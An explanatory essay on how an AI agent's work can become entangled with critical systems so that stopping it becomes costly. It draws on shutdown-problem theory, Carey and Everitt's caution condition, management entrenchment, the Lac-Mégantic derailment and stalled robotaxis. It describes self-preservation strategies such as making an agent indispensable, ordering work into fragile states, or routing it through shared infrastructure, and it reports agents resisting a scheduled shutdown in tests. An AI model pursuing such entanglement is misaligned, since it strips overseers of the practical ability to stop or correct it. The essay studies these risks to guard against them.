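# Making shutdown costly: how an AI agent's work can become entangled with critical systems

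## What it means to stop an agent, and how stopping can become costly

An AI agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a complex task with little human involvement. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with halting dangerous machines, distinguishes agents from chatbots by their access to tools. An agent can run code, change files, use a browser and log in to outside services, so it can take actions that a chatbot could only describe. Agents vary in how autonomous they are. Some propose each step and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously and a person checks on them occasionally.

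Sometimes the people who run an agent need it to stop. It may be making mistakes, an intruder may have taken it over, or its task may no longer be useful. A *stop request* is an instruction to stop work, given by the *operator*, the person or organization entitled to give it. The agent might disobey, but obeying might also do harm. If stopping the agent would hurt other people, the operator may decide to let it run, and then even an agent that would have obeyed any stop request keeps going because nobody makes one.

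The *cost of stopping* an agent is the harm that stopping it causes to the operator or anyone else. *Entanglement* is any arrangement of the agent's work, intended or not, that raises this cost.

### Why an unfinished task is a reason to keep running

An agent can have a reason to stay on even if it doesn't fear death. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) give the basic argument in *The Off-Switch Game*: an agent that maximises some objective cannot achieve it once it is off. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) explains that this holds only if the task requires the agent to keep running for some time and the agent's goal stays the same throughout. The argument doesn't apply if the agent can hand the job to someone else, or if the job is just to start a process that then runs by itself.

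Where it does apply, the chance of a stop reduces the agent's expected success. Clark writes this reduction as *d = vL*, where *v* is the probability that humans intervene and *L* is the expected loss to the goal if they do. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a stop that would destroy half the task's value, the reduction is a twentieth of that value. Anything that makes people less likely to intervene makes the reduction smaller.

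This establishes only an incentive, which is weaker than a prediction, and it depends on several assumptions. Clark's agent treats its goal and its own competence as settled, so it doesn't count catching errors as a benefit of intervention. An agent that expects its overseers to catch its mistakes can gain from their oversight, in which case *d* may be negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reach a related conclusion, that an agent unsure what its objective should be has a reason to keep its off switch working if it treats a human's decision to switch it off as information about that objective.

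Thorstad (2026) raises another objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. A real agent may have many goals, and some of them, such as respect for what people want, could count against staying on. Even if survival helps with one goal, the agent won't necessarily pursue survival overall. Thorstad is mainly arguing against claims about existential catastrophe, but the objection applies just as well to an agent doing office work.

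Developers train modern agents rather than programming an objective into them, which raises the question of where an agent's goal comes from. Clark cites a formal argument by Krakovna and Kramar (2023) that an agent which has learned some goal consistent with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. That argument assumes that training produces a goal, and Clark treats it as an open question whether the most advanced trained systems represent shutdown as undesirable. Some behavioural evidence comes from the tests in *ShutdownMod* (2026), where agents that failed to comply with a scheduled shutdown usually gave the task as their reason.

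It seems safe to say at least that an agent does better by running until its task is done if it pursues only that task and sees no value in correction.

### Blocking a stop and raising its price

An agent with this incentive could try to block the stop, for instance by ignoring the request or disabling the switch. It could also leave the switch alone and make people reluctant to use it. In Clark's terms, humans' power to override an agent is the product of their *capacity* to intervene, meaning that the switch exists and someone can throw it, and their *propensity* to do so. Blocking the stop reduces capacity, while making a stop more disruptive reduces propensity and leaves capacity intact.

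Engineers have a direct response to an agent that tries to block its own shutdown. Perez points out that a model only emits requests, such as a request to send an email, and an ordinary program carries them out. Whoever controls that program can revoke a password, close an account or cut a connection, regardless of what the model produces. Perez also warns that in practice this control is often split among several companies. But being able to cut a connection doesn't help an operator who hesitates to do so because a hospital ward depends on what runs over it.

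Definitions of good shutdown behaviour can also miss this problem. Thorstad requires an agent to shut down when requested, not try to prevent shutdown requests, and otherwise pursue its goals competently. An agent whose work is badly entangled can meet the first requirement. Whether it meets the second depends on how the entanglement came about. An agent that arranged its work so that nobody would want to stop it has, in a fairly natural sense, tried to prevent the request. If the task was simply awkward to interrupt, the agent hasn't tried to prevent anything, but stopping it does the operator the same harm. Carey and Everitt's condition of *caution* addresses that harm directly by requiring that shutting the agent down leave people, in expectation, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

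The propensity to intervene can fall for a good reason: the agent has earned trust. Clark distinguishes trust from what he calls capture. People who trust an agent keep their full power to intervene, see the agent clearly, and choose to leave it alone. In capture, the agent has degraded their information, their options or their ability to coordinate. Entanglement is unusual because it needs no deception. It can worsen the operator's options alone, so the operator may still know that the agent is faulty and have a working switch within reach.

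Clark lists *indispensability* among the responses open to an agent facing a human override. Without committing any hostile act, the agent becomes so important to things people value that they grow less likely to intervene. The agent has to put effort into being useful, and the strategy fails if people build substitutes. It is hard to police because people deploy agents to be useful, so a very good agent and one trying to become irreplaceable might behave the same way for a long time.

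### Three meanings of "stop"

Perez objects to treating stopping as a single act that takes a machine from running to not running. Even escalators have more than one kind of stop. Washington's transit system used a "glide stop" for ordinary halts, which brought the steps gently to rest within 60 inches, whereas an emergency stop takes effect at once and can injure riders. For agents, it is useful to distinguish three meanings of stopping, because an arrangement that makes one kind of stop disruptive may not do the same for another.

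In a *freeze*, the agent takes no further action from the moment someone asks. In software, the timing is slightly less exact. *Task-State Governance* (2026) describes a control system for agents that operate ordinary programs through their screens. A pause in that system halts the agent at the boundary of its current step. If the user then revises the task, the system discards any action the agent was still composing under the old instructions, but it does not undo actions the agent has already sent.

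In a *safe-state stop*, the agent first brings whatever it controls to a condition that is safe to leave, and then stops. The *wind-down* is the period between the stop request and the safe state. The agent still acts during this period, which is a concern if the operator is stopping it because they no longer trust it.

An *undo* goes further and reverses the agent's actions so far, or compensates for them. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines such a rollback as returning the agent to a saved checkpoint, then running a compensating action, if one is available, for every change the agent has made to the outside world since that checkpoint. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) explains that restoring a checkpoint does not in general restore the payment systems, mailboxes and databases the agent has touched. Compensating for those changes is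 the harder step, and it has limits. An agent can send a note cancelling an earlier order, but someone may already have acted on the order.

The cost of stopping an agent includes harm that the stop causes, but not earlier harm that it fails to repair. Perez imagines a misaligned agent in charge of a country's energy allocation. It diverts power to its own computation, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. After the agent is halted, the plants take days to regain capacity, and in the meantime the population has no *fallback*, meaning a tested way of keeping a service going without the agent. The agent's earlier actions caused this water shortage, so it isn't part of the cost of stopping. The shortage would count if the plants were running and halting the agent shut them down.

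### The hospital example

Suppose an agent is moving a hospital's medication orders from an old computer system to a new one, a job that takes ten hours. Partway through, the operator suspects that the agent is converting doses wrongly. The operator expects 40 units of harm if the agent continues and 5 if they stop it at a convenient moment. Only the relative size of these numbers matters.

A freeze would leave every order where it is, with some patients' orders in the old system, some in the new one and perhaps one patient's list half copied. A safe-state stop would have the agent finish or withdraw the list it is working on, record which system holds each patient's orders, and then stop. An undo would put the orders back in the old system as they were before the move. It would also alert the wards to any wrong dose a nurse had already given, since that can't be reversed.

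Stopping the agent costs only 5 if the moment is convenient and the work is conveniently arranged. Entanglement raises that cost without changing the 40 that the errors cost. If stopping came to cost more than the errors, even an operator who was sure the agent was making them would have a reason to leave it running.

### Three forms of entanglement

The agent may be indispensable, so that its *dependants*, the people or systems that rely on its work, have no alternative when it halts. In the hospital, the agent might also have been answering the pharmacists' questions about doses, and the staff who used to answer them might have moved to other jobs. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which an organisation keeps its legal authority over a system and its physical access to it, but finds it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative.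 This dependence can get worse over time even if the agent never changes, because people forget how to do the work.

The work may also pass through a *fragile intermediate state*, a point partway through a task when stopping does more harm than stopping before or after it. Five hours into the move, neither system holds a complete set of orders. This problem ends when the ten-hour move does, so it can arise even if nobody depends on the agent in the long run. How much harm an interruption does depends on the order of the work. If the agent moves one patient at a time, an interruption causes confusion about only one patient. If it moves everyone's names first and everyone's doses later, the work is fragile for most of the ten hours.

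In the remaining form, the agent's work is tied to infrastructure that others use. Suppose the agent sends its orders through the same messaging service that the laboratory uses for blood results, and the only quick way to cut off the agent is to shut the service down. Stopping the agent would then disrupt the laboratory, which needs the service but not the agent and may never have heard of the agent. A separate connection for the agent would prevent this disruption entirely, but it would not do so in the pharmacists' case.

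Each of these can arise by design, by training or by accident. A vendor may deliberately make a product hard to remove in order to keep the contract, or an agent may reason about being stopped and choose an arrangement for that reason. Training could produce the same arrangements without anyone reasoning about stops. If developers reward finished tasks and give nothing for interrupted ones, they may reinforce whatever habits happen to discourage interruption: taking on more of the pharmacists' work, leaving cleanup to the end, or running everything through a shared service. The same arrangements can also arise by accident, because moving any large set of records is messy partway through, hospitals share messaging services to save money, and staff leave.

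Serious disruption from stopping an agent is poor evidence, by itself, that the agent is trying to avoid being stopped, because the half-moved records look the same whatever the cause. The cause does affect the remedy. A hospital can renegotiate with a vendor or change a migration plan, but a habit the agent learned in training will show up again in its next job.

### Sourbut on dependence

*Can't we just unplug it?* (2023), an early and readable account by Oly Sourbut, looks at what makes systems in general hard to unplug. It mostly sets aside whether an AI system would want to stay on. The piece grew out of a visit to the UK Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, where officials had asked more or less the title question about dangerous AI.

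Sourbut says that when people call something "too big to fail", they usually mean it is too big for anyone to let it fail without substantial collateral damage. Some systems become foundations for other things of value, and removing them damages those things. The oxygen in the atmosphere is an extreme case. Early photosynthesis put it there and killed off almost all earlier life. Most living things would now die without it, though no one designed that dependence.

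Sourbut gives two reasons why such systems are hard to unplug. The obvious one is that unplugging them does damage, which makes it less desirable. The other, which he thinks may matter more, is that the damage falls on particular people. Someone who stands to lose a livelihood, or only a comfort, has some incentive to resist the removal, which raises the question of who the "we" in "can't we just unplug it?" is. In the hospital example, one operator weighs 5 against 40. If the harm were spread over a laboratory, several wards and a software vendor, each might have its own opinion about whether the agent should stop.

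Developers have their own reasons to let dependence on their systems grow, at least while they compete for market share. Sourbut expected collateral damage to be the most immediate obstacle to unplugging AI systems, and suspected that emotional attachment might produce as much resistance as economic need. On this forecast, a great deal of entanglement could develop before any agent tries to cause it.

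He suggests avoiding dependence on capable but unproven systems, or else planning in advance how to relieve the harm when a dangerous one has to be shut down. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise recommends independent fallbacks, people who retain the expertise, and tested transition procedures. All of these cost money while nothing is going wrong. The hospital, for example, might have to pay to keep the old system running and up to date for a few weeks after the move.

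## How an obedient agent can still avoid being stopped

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) tried to define mathematically when a person stays in control of an AI system that they can ask to shut down. They give three conditions and prove that an agent meeting all of them benefits its operator, or at least does no harm on average. The two more obvious conditions are that the agent obeys stop requests and that the operator makes those requests when they should. They include the third, caution, because an agent could satisfy the other two and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

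### The shutdown problem

Carey and Everitt's *shutdown problem* has five steps. The agent makes a decision. The operator sees some of the results and decides whether to request a stop. The agent then decides whether to comply. It shuts down or keeps running. Finally, the operator ends up better or worse off, which the model represents as a number, the operator's utility.

Carey and Everitt treat the exchange as a snapshot of a longer one in which the operator could ask the agent to stop at any moment. The agent's opening decision therefore represents everything it did before the operator had to choose, including any entanglement. In the hospital example, this is when the agent chose to move all the names before all the doses, or to send its orders through the laboratory's messaging service.

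The model also separates the agent's decision to comply from the shutdown itself. An agent might decide to comply but fail because it earlier handed work to other programs that ignore the operator. Or the operator might pull the plug, whatever the agent decides. The running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the person doesn't want to leave, or open a new chat window after they have left. Obedience and vigilance are meant to rule out both behaviours, neither of which is entanglement.

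### Obedience, vigilance and caution

*H* = 0 means a stop request, and *S* = 0 means a shutdown. *U* is the operator's utility, *U₀* is what that utility would be if the agent shut down, and *O* is whatever the operator can observe when deciding. *P* and *E* are probabilities and averages given how the agent actually behaves.

**Obedience:** *P*(*S* = 0 | do(*H* = 0)) = 1

The agent is certain to shut down on request. The "do" means someone imposes the request from outside, so the agent would obey even requests that this operator would never have made.

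**Vigilance:** if *E*[*U* | *O*] < *E*[*U₀* | *O*], then *H* = 0

A vigilant operator requests a stop whenever letting the agent continue seems worse than stopping it, given what they can see. They may also request stops at other times. The agent has to *ensure* vigilance, so it mustn't cause the operator to miss a stop they should have requested.

**Caution:** *E*[*U₀*] ≥ 0

On average, shutting the agent down leaves the operator no worse off than a neutral level, which Carey and Everitt set at zero.

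None of these conditions depends on what the agent intends. A badly ordered migration counts as incautious whether the agent planned it that way, learned the habit in training or followed a poor specification. Carey and Everitt see this as an advantage because people can test behaviour without looking inside the agent.

### The loophole

In the hospital example, the agent converts doses wrongly. Letting it continue is worth −40 to the operator and stopping it at a convenient moment is worth −5, so a vigilant operator stops it. But if the agent's work is so entangled with the hospital's systems that stopping it is worth −45, continuing is the better option, and a vigilant operator can leave it running. This can happen even though the agent has told no lies and would shut down at once if anyone asked.

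An agent can also reduce the number of stop requests by doing its job well, which raises the value of carrying on. Caution permits this because it restricts only what happens when the agent stops. A very good agent may therefore look like one trying to become irreplaceable, but the operator can partly distinguish them by asking what a stop would do. This doesn't always work, because a good agent can lower the value of stopping without trying to, for instance if the hospital reassigns the pharmacists who used to do its work.

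Carey and Everitt's verbal description of vigilance differs slightly from their formula. In the description, the operator requests a shutdown whenever letting the agent proceed has negative expected utility. The formula compares proceeding with stopping, so the two rules agree only when stopping is worth exactly zero. An operator who followed the verbal rule would stop the entangled hospital agent, because proceeding is worth −40, and would end up with −45, a loss of 5 units. In return, an agent that knows the operator will stop it anyway gains nothing by making shutdown more harmful. Few hospital managers could keep to this policy with patients on the ward, though, and an agent might reasonably doubt that they would.

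### Why the three conditions guarantee a benefit

The proof is short. Divide everything the operator might observe into situations where carrying on is worse than stopping and situations where it isn't. Where carrying on is worse, a vigilant operator makes a stop request and an obedient agent shuts down, so the operator gets the value of stopping. Everywhere else, carrying on is at least as good as stopping. So the operator always gets at least the value of stopping, and averaging over all the situations gives

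*E*[*U*] ≥ *E*[*U₀*].

Caution says that *E*[*U₀*] is at least zero, so *E*[*U*] is at least zero too.

If the agent isn't cautious, the argument establishes only the first inequality, that the operator does no worse than by stopping. This offers little protection when stopping is terrible. The entangled hospital satisfies the inequality because −40 is greater than −45, but the operator still loses 40 units.

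Caution matters even for an agent that doesn't need to be told to stop. Carey and Everitt call an agent *shutdown aligned* if it shuts itself down whenever stopping would be better, whether or not anyone asks. They prove that such an agent benefits the operator if it is also cautious. Without caution, it could make stopping disastrous and then correctly conclude that it should carry on.

### Why non-obstruction isn't enough

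Some researchers have suggested that what people really want from a controllable AI system is that it not obstruct them, even if they change their minds about what they want. Carey and Everitt call this *non-obstruction*. Their version requires that the operator do at least as well with the agent as by shutting it down, even if the operator's values change and their stop requests change to match. Carey and Everitt consider only changes that leave a vigilant operator vigilant.

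They prove in Theorem 14 that an agent is non-obstructive under all such changes if and only if it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The "if" direction follows from the first inequality in the proof above. For the "only if" direction, they show that if an agent would ever disobey or let vigilance lapse, then under some set of values that failure harms the operator by an arbitrarily large amount.

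The theorem does not include caution, so the loophole remains. Non-obstruction compares the outcome of leaving the agent on with the outcome of shutting it down after its first decision, so an agent that uses that decision to make shutdown worse has an easier standard to meet. Comparing against never having switched the agent on would avoid this problem, because the agent can't change what would have happened without it.

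### A cautious agent can still be costly to stop

Caution depends on the average value of stopping, so an agent can be cautious even if stopping it would be very bad for the operator in some states. Suppose an agent's work has ten equally likely states, and stopping is worth +1 to the operator in nine of them and −5 in the tenth. The average is (9 − 5)/10 = +0.4, so the agent is cautious. If the agent starts doing harm in the tenth state and carrying on there is worth −4, a vigilant operator will leave it running because stopping it would be worse.

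This is consistent with the theorem, because the operator gets at least +1 in each of the nine good states and −4 in the bad one, for an average of at least +0.5. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, summarises the result as a guarantee that an obedient and cautious system will not harm a vigilant overseer. That guarantee holds on average but not in the bad state.

The average also doesn't reflect when the operator is likely to want to stop the agent. Stopping it halfway through a records migration would be disruptive, but that is also about when the wards would start noticing wrong doses. If disruptive moments coincide with suspicious ones, an agent that is easy to stop most of the time could still be hard to stop when the operator has reason to do so.

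Carey and Everitt assume that the utility numbers already reflect any aversion to risk. If an operator dreaded the tenth state enough to score stopping there at −10, the average would be −0.1 and the agent would fail the test. The assumption helps with rare disasters if someone has scored them properly, but it doesn't help an operator who honestly scores the tenth state at −5 and then ends up in it.

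A stricter condition would require stopping to be harmless in every situation the operator might observe: *E*[*U₀* | *O*] ≥ 0 for each *O*. An operator facing a −4 agent could then always do better by stopping it. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes caution this way, as the condition that shutting down is never harmful, which is stronger than the original formula. In the paper's own model, agents can't leave a set of "safe states" once they have entered it, and a designer can choose to count only harmless shutdowns as safe. But these agents only have to reach a safe state eventually, even if they are asked to stop sooner, so a harmless stop could still come too late.

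The strict condition would also rule out a lot of ordinary work. Stopping five hours into the hospital's migration does some harm even if everyone has been careful, as does stopping in the middle of surgery. A compromise would be to list the circumstances in which stopping must be harmless. Thorstad limits a related requirement, that agents not try to prevent shutdown requests, to specified circumstances, because the desirable shutdown behaviour may differ between circumstances. For the hospital, the list might include every point at which someone is due to check the agent's work.

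### What counts as zero

Carey and Everitt say only that zero is a "neutral" level of utility, and that any scale can be shifted so that zero marks whatever level is required. That is enough for the proof, but anyone applying the condition has to choose the level, and the choice can determine whether an agent meets the condition.

Suppose the hospital's agent has done 20 units of good over a year, and stopping it now would do 15 units of harm because nobody else can answer the pharmacists' questions. The agent counts as cautious if zero means never having had it, because stopping then leaves the hospital at +5. It doesn't if zero means the hospital's position just before the stop, because stopping is then worth −15. Either way, the operator will put up with almost 15 units of further harm before stopping is worth it. So an agent can be cautious even when stopping it would do a lot of harm,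 as long as its past benefits are counted and outweigh that harm.

The reverse can happen too. In Perez's desalination example, the water shortage isn't part of the cost of stopping, which covers only what the stop adds. But the shortage would still count against caution on a baseline of never having had the agent, because caution covers the total position after a stop, and the country remains worse off after the shutdown.

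The proof also concerns only a single operator's utility, so other people's losses count only if the operator cares about them. If the operator doesn't care that the laboratory loses its blood results when the messaging service goes down, the agent can pass the test even though the laboratory still loses them.

The value of stopping also depends on the kind of stop the operator uses. Carey and Everitt's model has one kind of shutdown, but they acknowledge that directly switching off a system in charge of an electricity network may be dangerous. Ideally, they say, the system would cease its influence on the world and responsibly return control to the user, which is closer to a safe-state stop than to a freeze. If a freeze would do 30 units of harm to the hospital and a safe-state stop would do 5, the agent might be cautious about one and not the other. An operator who doesn't trust the agent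 to carry out the wind-down may have only the freeze available.

### Does caution require knowing what people want?

To tell whether an agent is cautious, someone has to know how good or bad things would be after a shutdown, by the operator's own standards. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that this is a problem for their own algorithm, which pursues any goal subject to the three conditions, because running it exactly requires the operator's true utility function. A developer who had that function could build an agent to maximise it directly, and stop requests would be much less useful. Researchers wanted agents that people could correct because developers might get the utility function wrong.

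Carey and Everitt reply that developers already have methods that aim at something like caution without full knowledge of human values, such as penalties that favour small or reversible effects. The definition gives researchers a precise target against which to judge these methods, and Carey and Everitt expect some to fall short. Their guarantees for indifference methods, which try to leave an agent with no preference about receiving a stop request, rest on the assumption that caution holds.

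I think caution requires less knowledge than it seems to. The agent only has to judge what would happen if it stopped, not rank every future it could bring about. A hospital can test this by halting an agent's migration of patient records on a copy and asking the pharmacists whether they could work with the result. The test won't reveal every harm, and people may disagree about how to weigh the harms it does reveal, but they can notice that half the doses are missing without a complete theory of human values.

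### Why an agent would pay for this early

Arranging work so that stopping it would be disruptive usually takes time or effort that the agent could have spent on its task, and any benefit comes later. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves a theorem about when an agent would accept that trade. He considers what preferences an agent with a shutdown button must have to be useful. The important quality in this theorem, his Third, is *patience*, a willingness to achieve less now to achieve more later.

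The theorem has four other assumptions:

- *Option Set Independence*: the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- *Pareto Indifference*: the agent cares only about how much it achieves at each step and when someone presses the button.
- *Completeness*: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.

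Given these assumptions, Thornley shows that an agent is willing to give up early success either to prevent a later shutdown or to cause one, in any case where it is patient in both directions. This means that it would give up some success now for a larger gain later, and would refuse a little extra success now if that meant a larger loss later. Suppose the agent prefers carrying on to being shut down. Because it is patient, it prefers sacrificing now for a larger gain later to carrying on without the sacrifice, so it also prefers making that sacrifice to making none and being shut down. If it prefers shutdown, similar reasoning shows that it would give up early success to be shut down. If it is indifferent, both results follow.

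Thornley considers an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Any reasonably useful agent of this kind would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first. Suppose it doesn't care whether it shuts down now or after one more step in which it discovers nothing. Then it prefers discovering nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second to discovering 50 and shutting down, so it will give up all 50 facts to keep the second step.

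That trade assumes the sacrifice is certain to work, but making a stop more disruptive only makes it less likely. If the agent maximises the expected number of facts, and one more step of 101 facts is at stake, giving up 50 facts is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a stop by about 50 percentage points. If ten such steps are at stake, a reduction of about 5 points is enough. An agent with a long job ahead of it therefore has more reason to give up facts for a small improvement in its chances, and more reason to do so at the start.

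The theorem is about what an agent would be willing to give up. It doesn't establish whether the agent could affect a shutdown or would notice one. Real trained agents may not have such orderly preferences. Thornley mentions agents that might disable switches, mislead people or make threats, and doesn't discuss entanglement specifically. But the proof doesn't depend on the method, so it applies to entanglement if the agent expects entanglement to work. The half of the result about *causing* shutdown matters less here. Thorstad doesn't treat causing shutdown as a fault, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown.

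An agent that learns what it should do from its operator's decisions has a reason not to raise the cost of stopping it, because doing so makes those decisions less informative. If stopping costs 45, an operator who lets the agent run has shown only that they expect it to do less than 45 units of harm. Clark notes that this incentive to defer weakens if the agent is overconfident about its objective or if people's decisions to intervene are too irrational for it to learn much from them.

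Thornley doubts that developers who trained an agent to dislike interfering with shutdown could currently be confident in the result. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference that came up in training, or its aversion might fail when the stakes were high enough. The first problem seems especially serious for entanglement, because moving the names before the doses looks like an ordinary decision about how to organise a job, which makes it harder to recognise and penalise than blocking a button.

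Thornley also considers making agents impatient, by rewarding early success more than late success. Impatient agents would give up less to avoid a shutdown, but they would also be worse at anything that takes planning. He has begun exploring agents that violate Completeness instead.

### Managers who make themselves costly to replace

In *Management Entrenchment* (1989), the economists Shleifer and Vishny describe a similar problem with human managers. In their model, a manager invests a company's money in assets that are worth more under that manager than under any replacement. Once the money is spent, the board ignores what the assets cost and considers only who can run them best, which is the current manager. That manager becomes harder to dismiss and can negotiate higher pay.

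For example, suppose that a replacement would earn a company 10 more than its current manager. A vigilant board would make the change, but the manager first spends 100 of spare cash upgrading a railway. The upgrade is worth 95 under the current manager, 75 under the replacement and nothing if resold. The replacement would now earn the company 10 more elsewhere but 20 less on the railway, so the board keeps the current manager, who is worth 10 more to the company. If the manager can claim half of that 10 as pay, the shareholders end up 20 worse off than if they had kept the cash and hired the replacement: 10 from the better manager they didn't get, 5 from the bad investment and 5 in pay. A manager who owns 2 per cent of the shares loses 0.4 on them but gains 5 in pay.

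The board acts sensibly at every point after the upgrade, as does the operator who leaves the entangled agent running. The mistake was allowing the upgrade, but the board may not have known enough then to object.

This works only if the investment is hard to reverse. Shleifer and Vishny say that hiring workers gives a manager little protection because a successor can fire them, whereas a specialised plant that can be sold only at a heavy loss protects the manager better. Valuable employees who are personally loyal to the manager also offer protection, since some may quit if the manager goes. Shleifer and Vishny extend the idea to anyone who values their job. A secretary might keep files that nobody else can follow, and a plant manager might always be in the middle of a project that only they can finish, so that replacing them at any point would leave work incomplete.

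Shleifer and Vishny's evidence is suggestive. Companies making acquisitions often lose market value, for instance, as one would expect if their managers were overpaying for job security. But they admit that it would be extremely difficult to rule out a simpler explanation, that managers just do what they enjoy, such as buying railways because they love railways. An outsider would have much the same difficulty telling whether an AI agent had entangled its work with critical systems deliberately or by accident.

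They suggest that boards can ration investment, providing more money only after seeing how a manager performs, or offer generous severance pay so that managers have less to fear from dismissal. An operator could likewise expand an agent's responsibilities slowly. Indifference methods, which compensate an agent for being shut down, are roughly similar to severance pay.

The analogy has limits. In the model, a manager is hard to replace only if he runs the new asset better than the replacement would. Stopping a software agent can cause trouble even if a better agent is available, because records may be left half-moved. But an operator can start another copy of the same software, which no board can do with a manager. That helps if the running agent has crashed or an intruder has taken it over, but not if the operator no longer trusts the AI model itself.

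The board also has to know that it depends on the manager, or the manager gains nothing. Likewise, if nobody realises that stopping the agent will cut off the laboratory, nobody will hesitate to stop it, and the laboratory will lose its results. An agent that entangled its work on purpose would want the operator to find out before asking it to stop. Accidental entanglement may stay hidden until someone stops the agent.

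Shleifer and Vishny can also assume that managers, like most people, want to keep their jobs and pay. An AI agent earns no salary and could gain only more time to run, which matters to it only if training has given it a goal that more time would serve.

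## When stopping means freezing: a parked train, stalled robotaxis and locked databases

When an agent freezes, everything around it keeps going, so the harm from stopping depends on how safely its half-finished work can be left unattended. A freight train in Quebec shows how badly this can go, though no AI was involved.

### The train at Lac-Mégantic

On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train for the night at Nantes, on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. The train had five locomotives and 72 tank cars carrying about 7.7 million litres of crude oil. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs the night almost minute by minute.

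Hand brakes and air brakes held the train. To set a hand brake, someone turns a handwheel on the vehicle, and the brake shoes then stay pressed against the wheels without power. The engineer set seven of these. The locomotives also had air brakes, which press the shoes on with compressed air. Air brakes always leak a little, so a compressor has to keep replacing the lost air, and it works only while a locomotive's engine is running. The engineer shut down four locomotives and left the fifth on.

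The fifth caught fire. Firefighters cut off its fuel, which put out the fire and stopped the engine at 23:58. They also switched off its electrical breakers, and both steps followed the railway's instructions. Over the next hour, air leaked out of the brakes. The Board calculated the braking force, in pounds:

| | Hand brakes | Locomotive air brakes | Total | Needed to hold the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
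| Before the leak | 48,600 | 215,500 | 264,100 | 146,700 |
| At 00:58 | 48,600 | 97,400 | 146,000 | 146,700 |

The train began to roll at 00:58. It ran about seven miles downhill, reached 65 miles an hour and derailed near the centre of Lac-Mégantic. The fires and explosions killed 47 people and destroyed 40 buildings.

The parked train stayed in place only because an engine was running. A stopped system may depend on something else running to stay stopped, and a person who shuts that thing off may not know this. Nobody had planned this entanglement, and the firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning engine.

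The railway's rules anticipated the danger by requiring the hand brakes to hold the train alone. The engineer tested them, but he left the locomotives' air brakes on during the test, so it showed only that the two kinds of brake together could hold the train. The Board concluded that he would have needed between 18 and 26 hand brakes to hold it without any air brakes. Crews had parked trains at Nantes in much the same way before without trouble, because they always left a locomotive running.

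A hospital could make the same mistake when it tests whether it can safely halt its migration agent. Suppose the agent has started a small program that redirects nurses to the new system when they look up a patient whose records have already moved. If the hospital freezes the agent but leaves this program running, nurses may notice nothing. Shutting down the whole computer in an emergency would also stop the redirection, and the test would not have revealed this.

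Two automatic defences also failed at Nantes. The tank cars had valves that apply their air brakes when pressure in the train's air pipe drops by roughly 3 pounds per square inch per minute, but the pressure was falling by only about 1. If the air had escaped faster, the train would probably have stayed put until morning. The lead locomotive also had a safety device that applies the brakes if the engineer stops responding. Cutting the power usually triggers such a device, but this one drew its power straight from the battery, so switching off the breakers had no effect.

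The danger was harder to notice because the train stood still for an hour after the engine stopped, and by the time it rolled the firefighters had left. The railway had sent a track foreman who had no experience of operating locomotives. The traffic controller knew that no engine was running, but assumed the engineer had set enough hand brakes. Starting another locomotive would have kept up the air pressure. In the Board's test on a similar train, the brakes took an hour and 35 minutes to weaken to the point at which the real train had rolled, so a half-hour trial halt would not have revealed the problem.

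### Robotaxis that stopped in the road

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025 and knocked out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Many of them stopped, and Fortune (2025) described cars sitting with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle of intersections where other drivers had to swerve around them.

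Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why some of its cars stopped. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote worker to confirm that its plan is safe. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road for a reply. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days and said they had worked in smaller outages. It promised to give the cars more information about power cuts so they could proceed more decisively.

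At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo disclosed that about 70 remote workers are on duty at any time for its whole global fleet. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* adds that the cars lost contact with the company when the mobile network failed, which Waymo's own account leaves out. With too few workers or no connection, a car designed to wait for a person would stay where it is until someone answers.

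Workers had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, according to SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transportation authority's account of the hearing. Stopped cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. The authority also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which is more than Waymo had in the city. It probably means stops rather than cars, because GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, gives nearly 1,600 stops of two minutes or longer.

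One stationary car is usually a nuisance that other drivers go round. Hundreds of stops on the same evening are much worse, especially when the city needs its roads clear for fire engines. Stopping to request help may have been sensible for each car alone, but the power cut made many cars send requests at once, which overloaded the people who could have got them moving again. An operator who estimates the harm of a freeze by halting one agent could therefore badly underestimate the harm of halting all of them, and the event that halts them all may also disable the fallback.

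Nobody had ordered these cars to freeze. When Waymo did order a stop, it had the cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, which is closer to a safe-state stop. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and he blamed regulators for requiring one. If Riggs is right, much of the disruption was avoidable, because it came from where the cars stopped.

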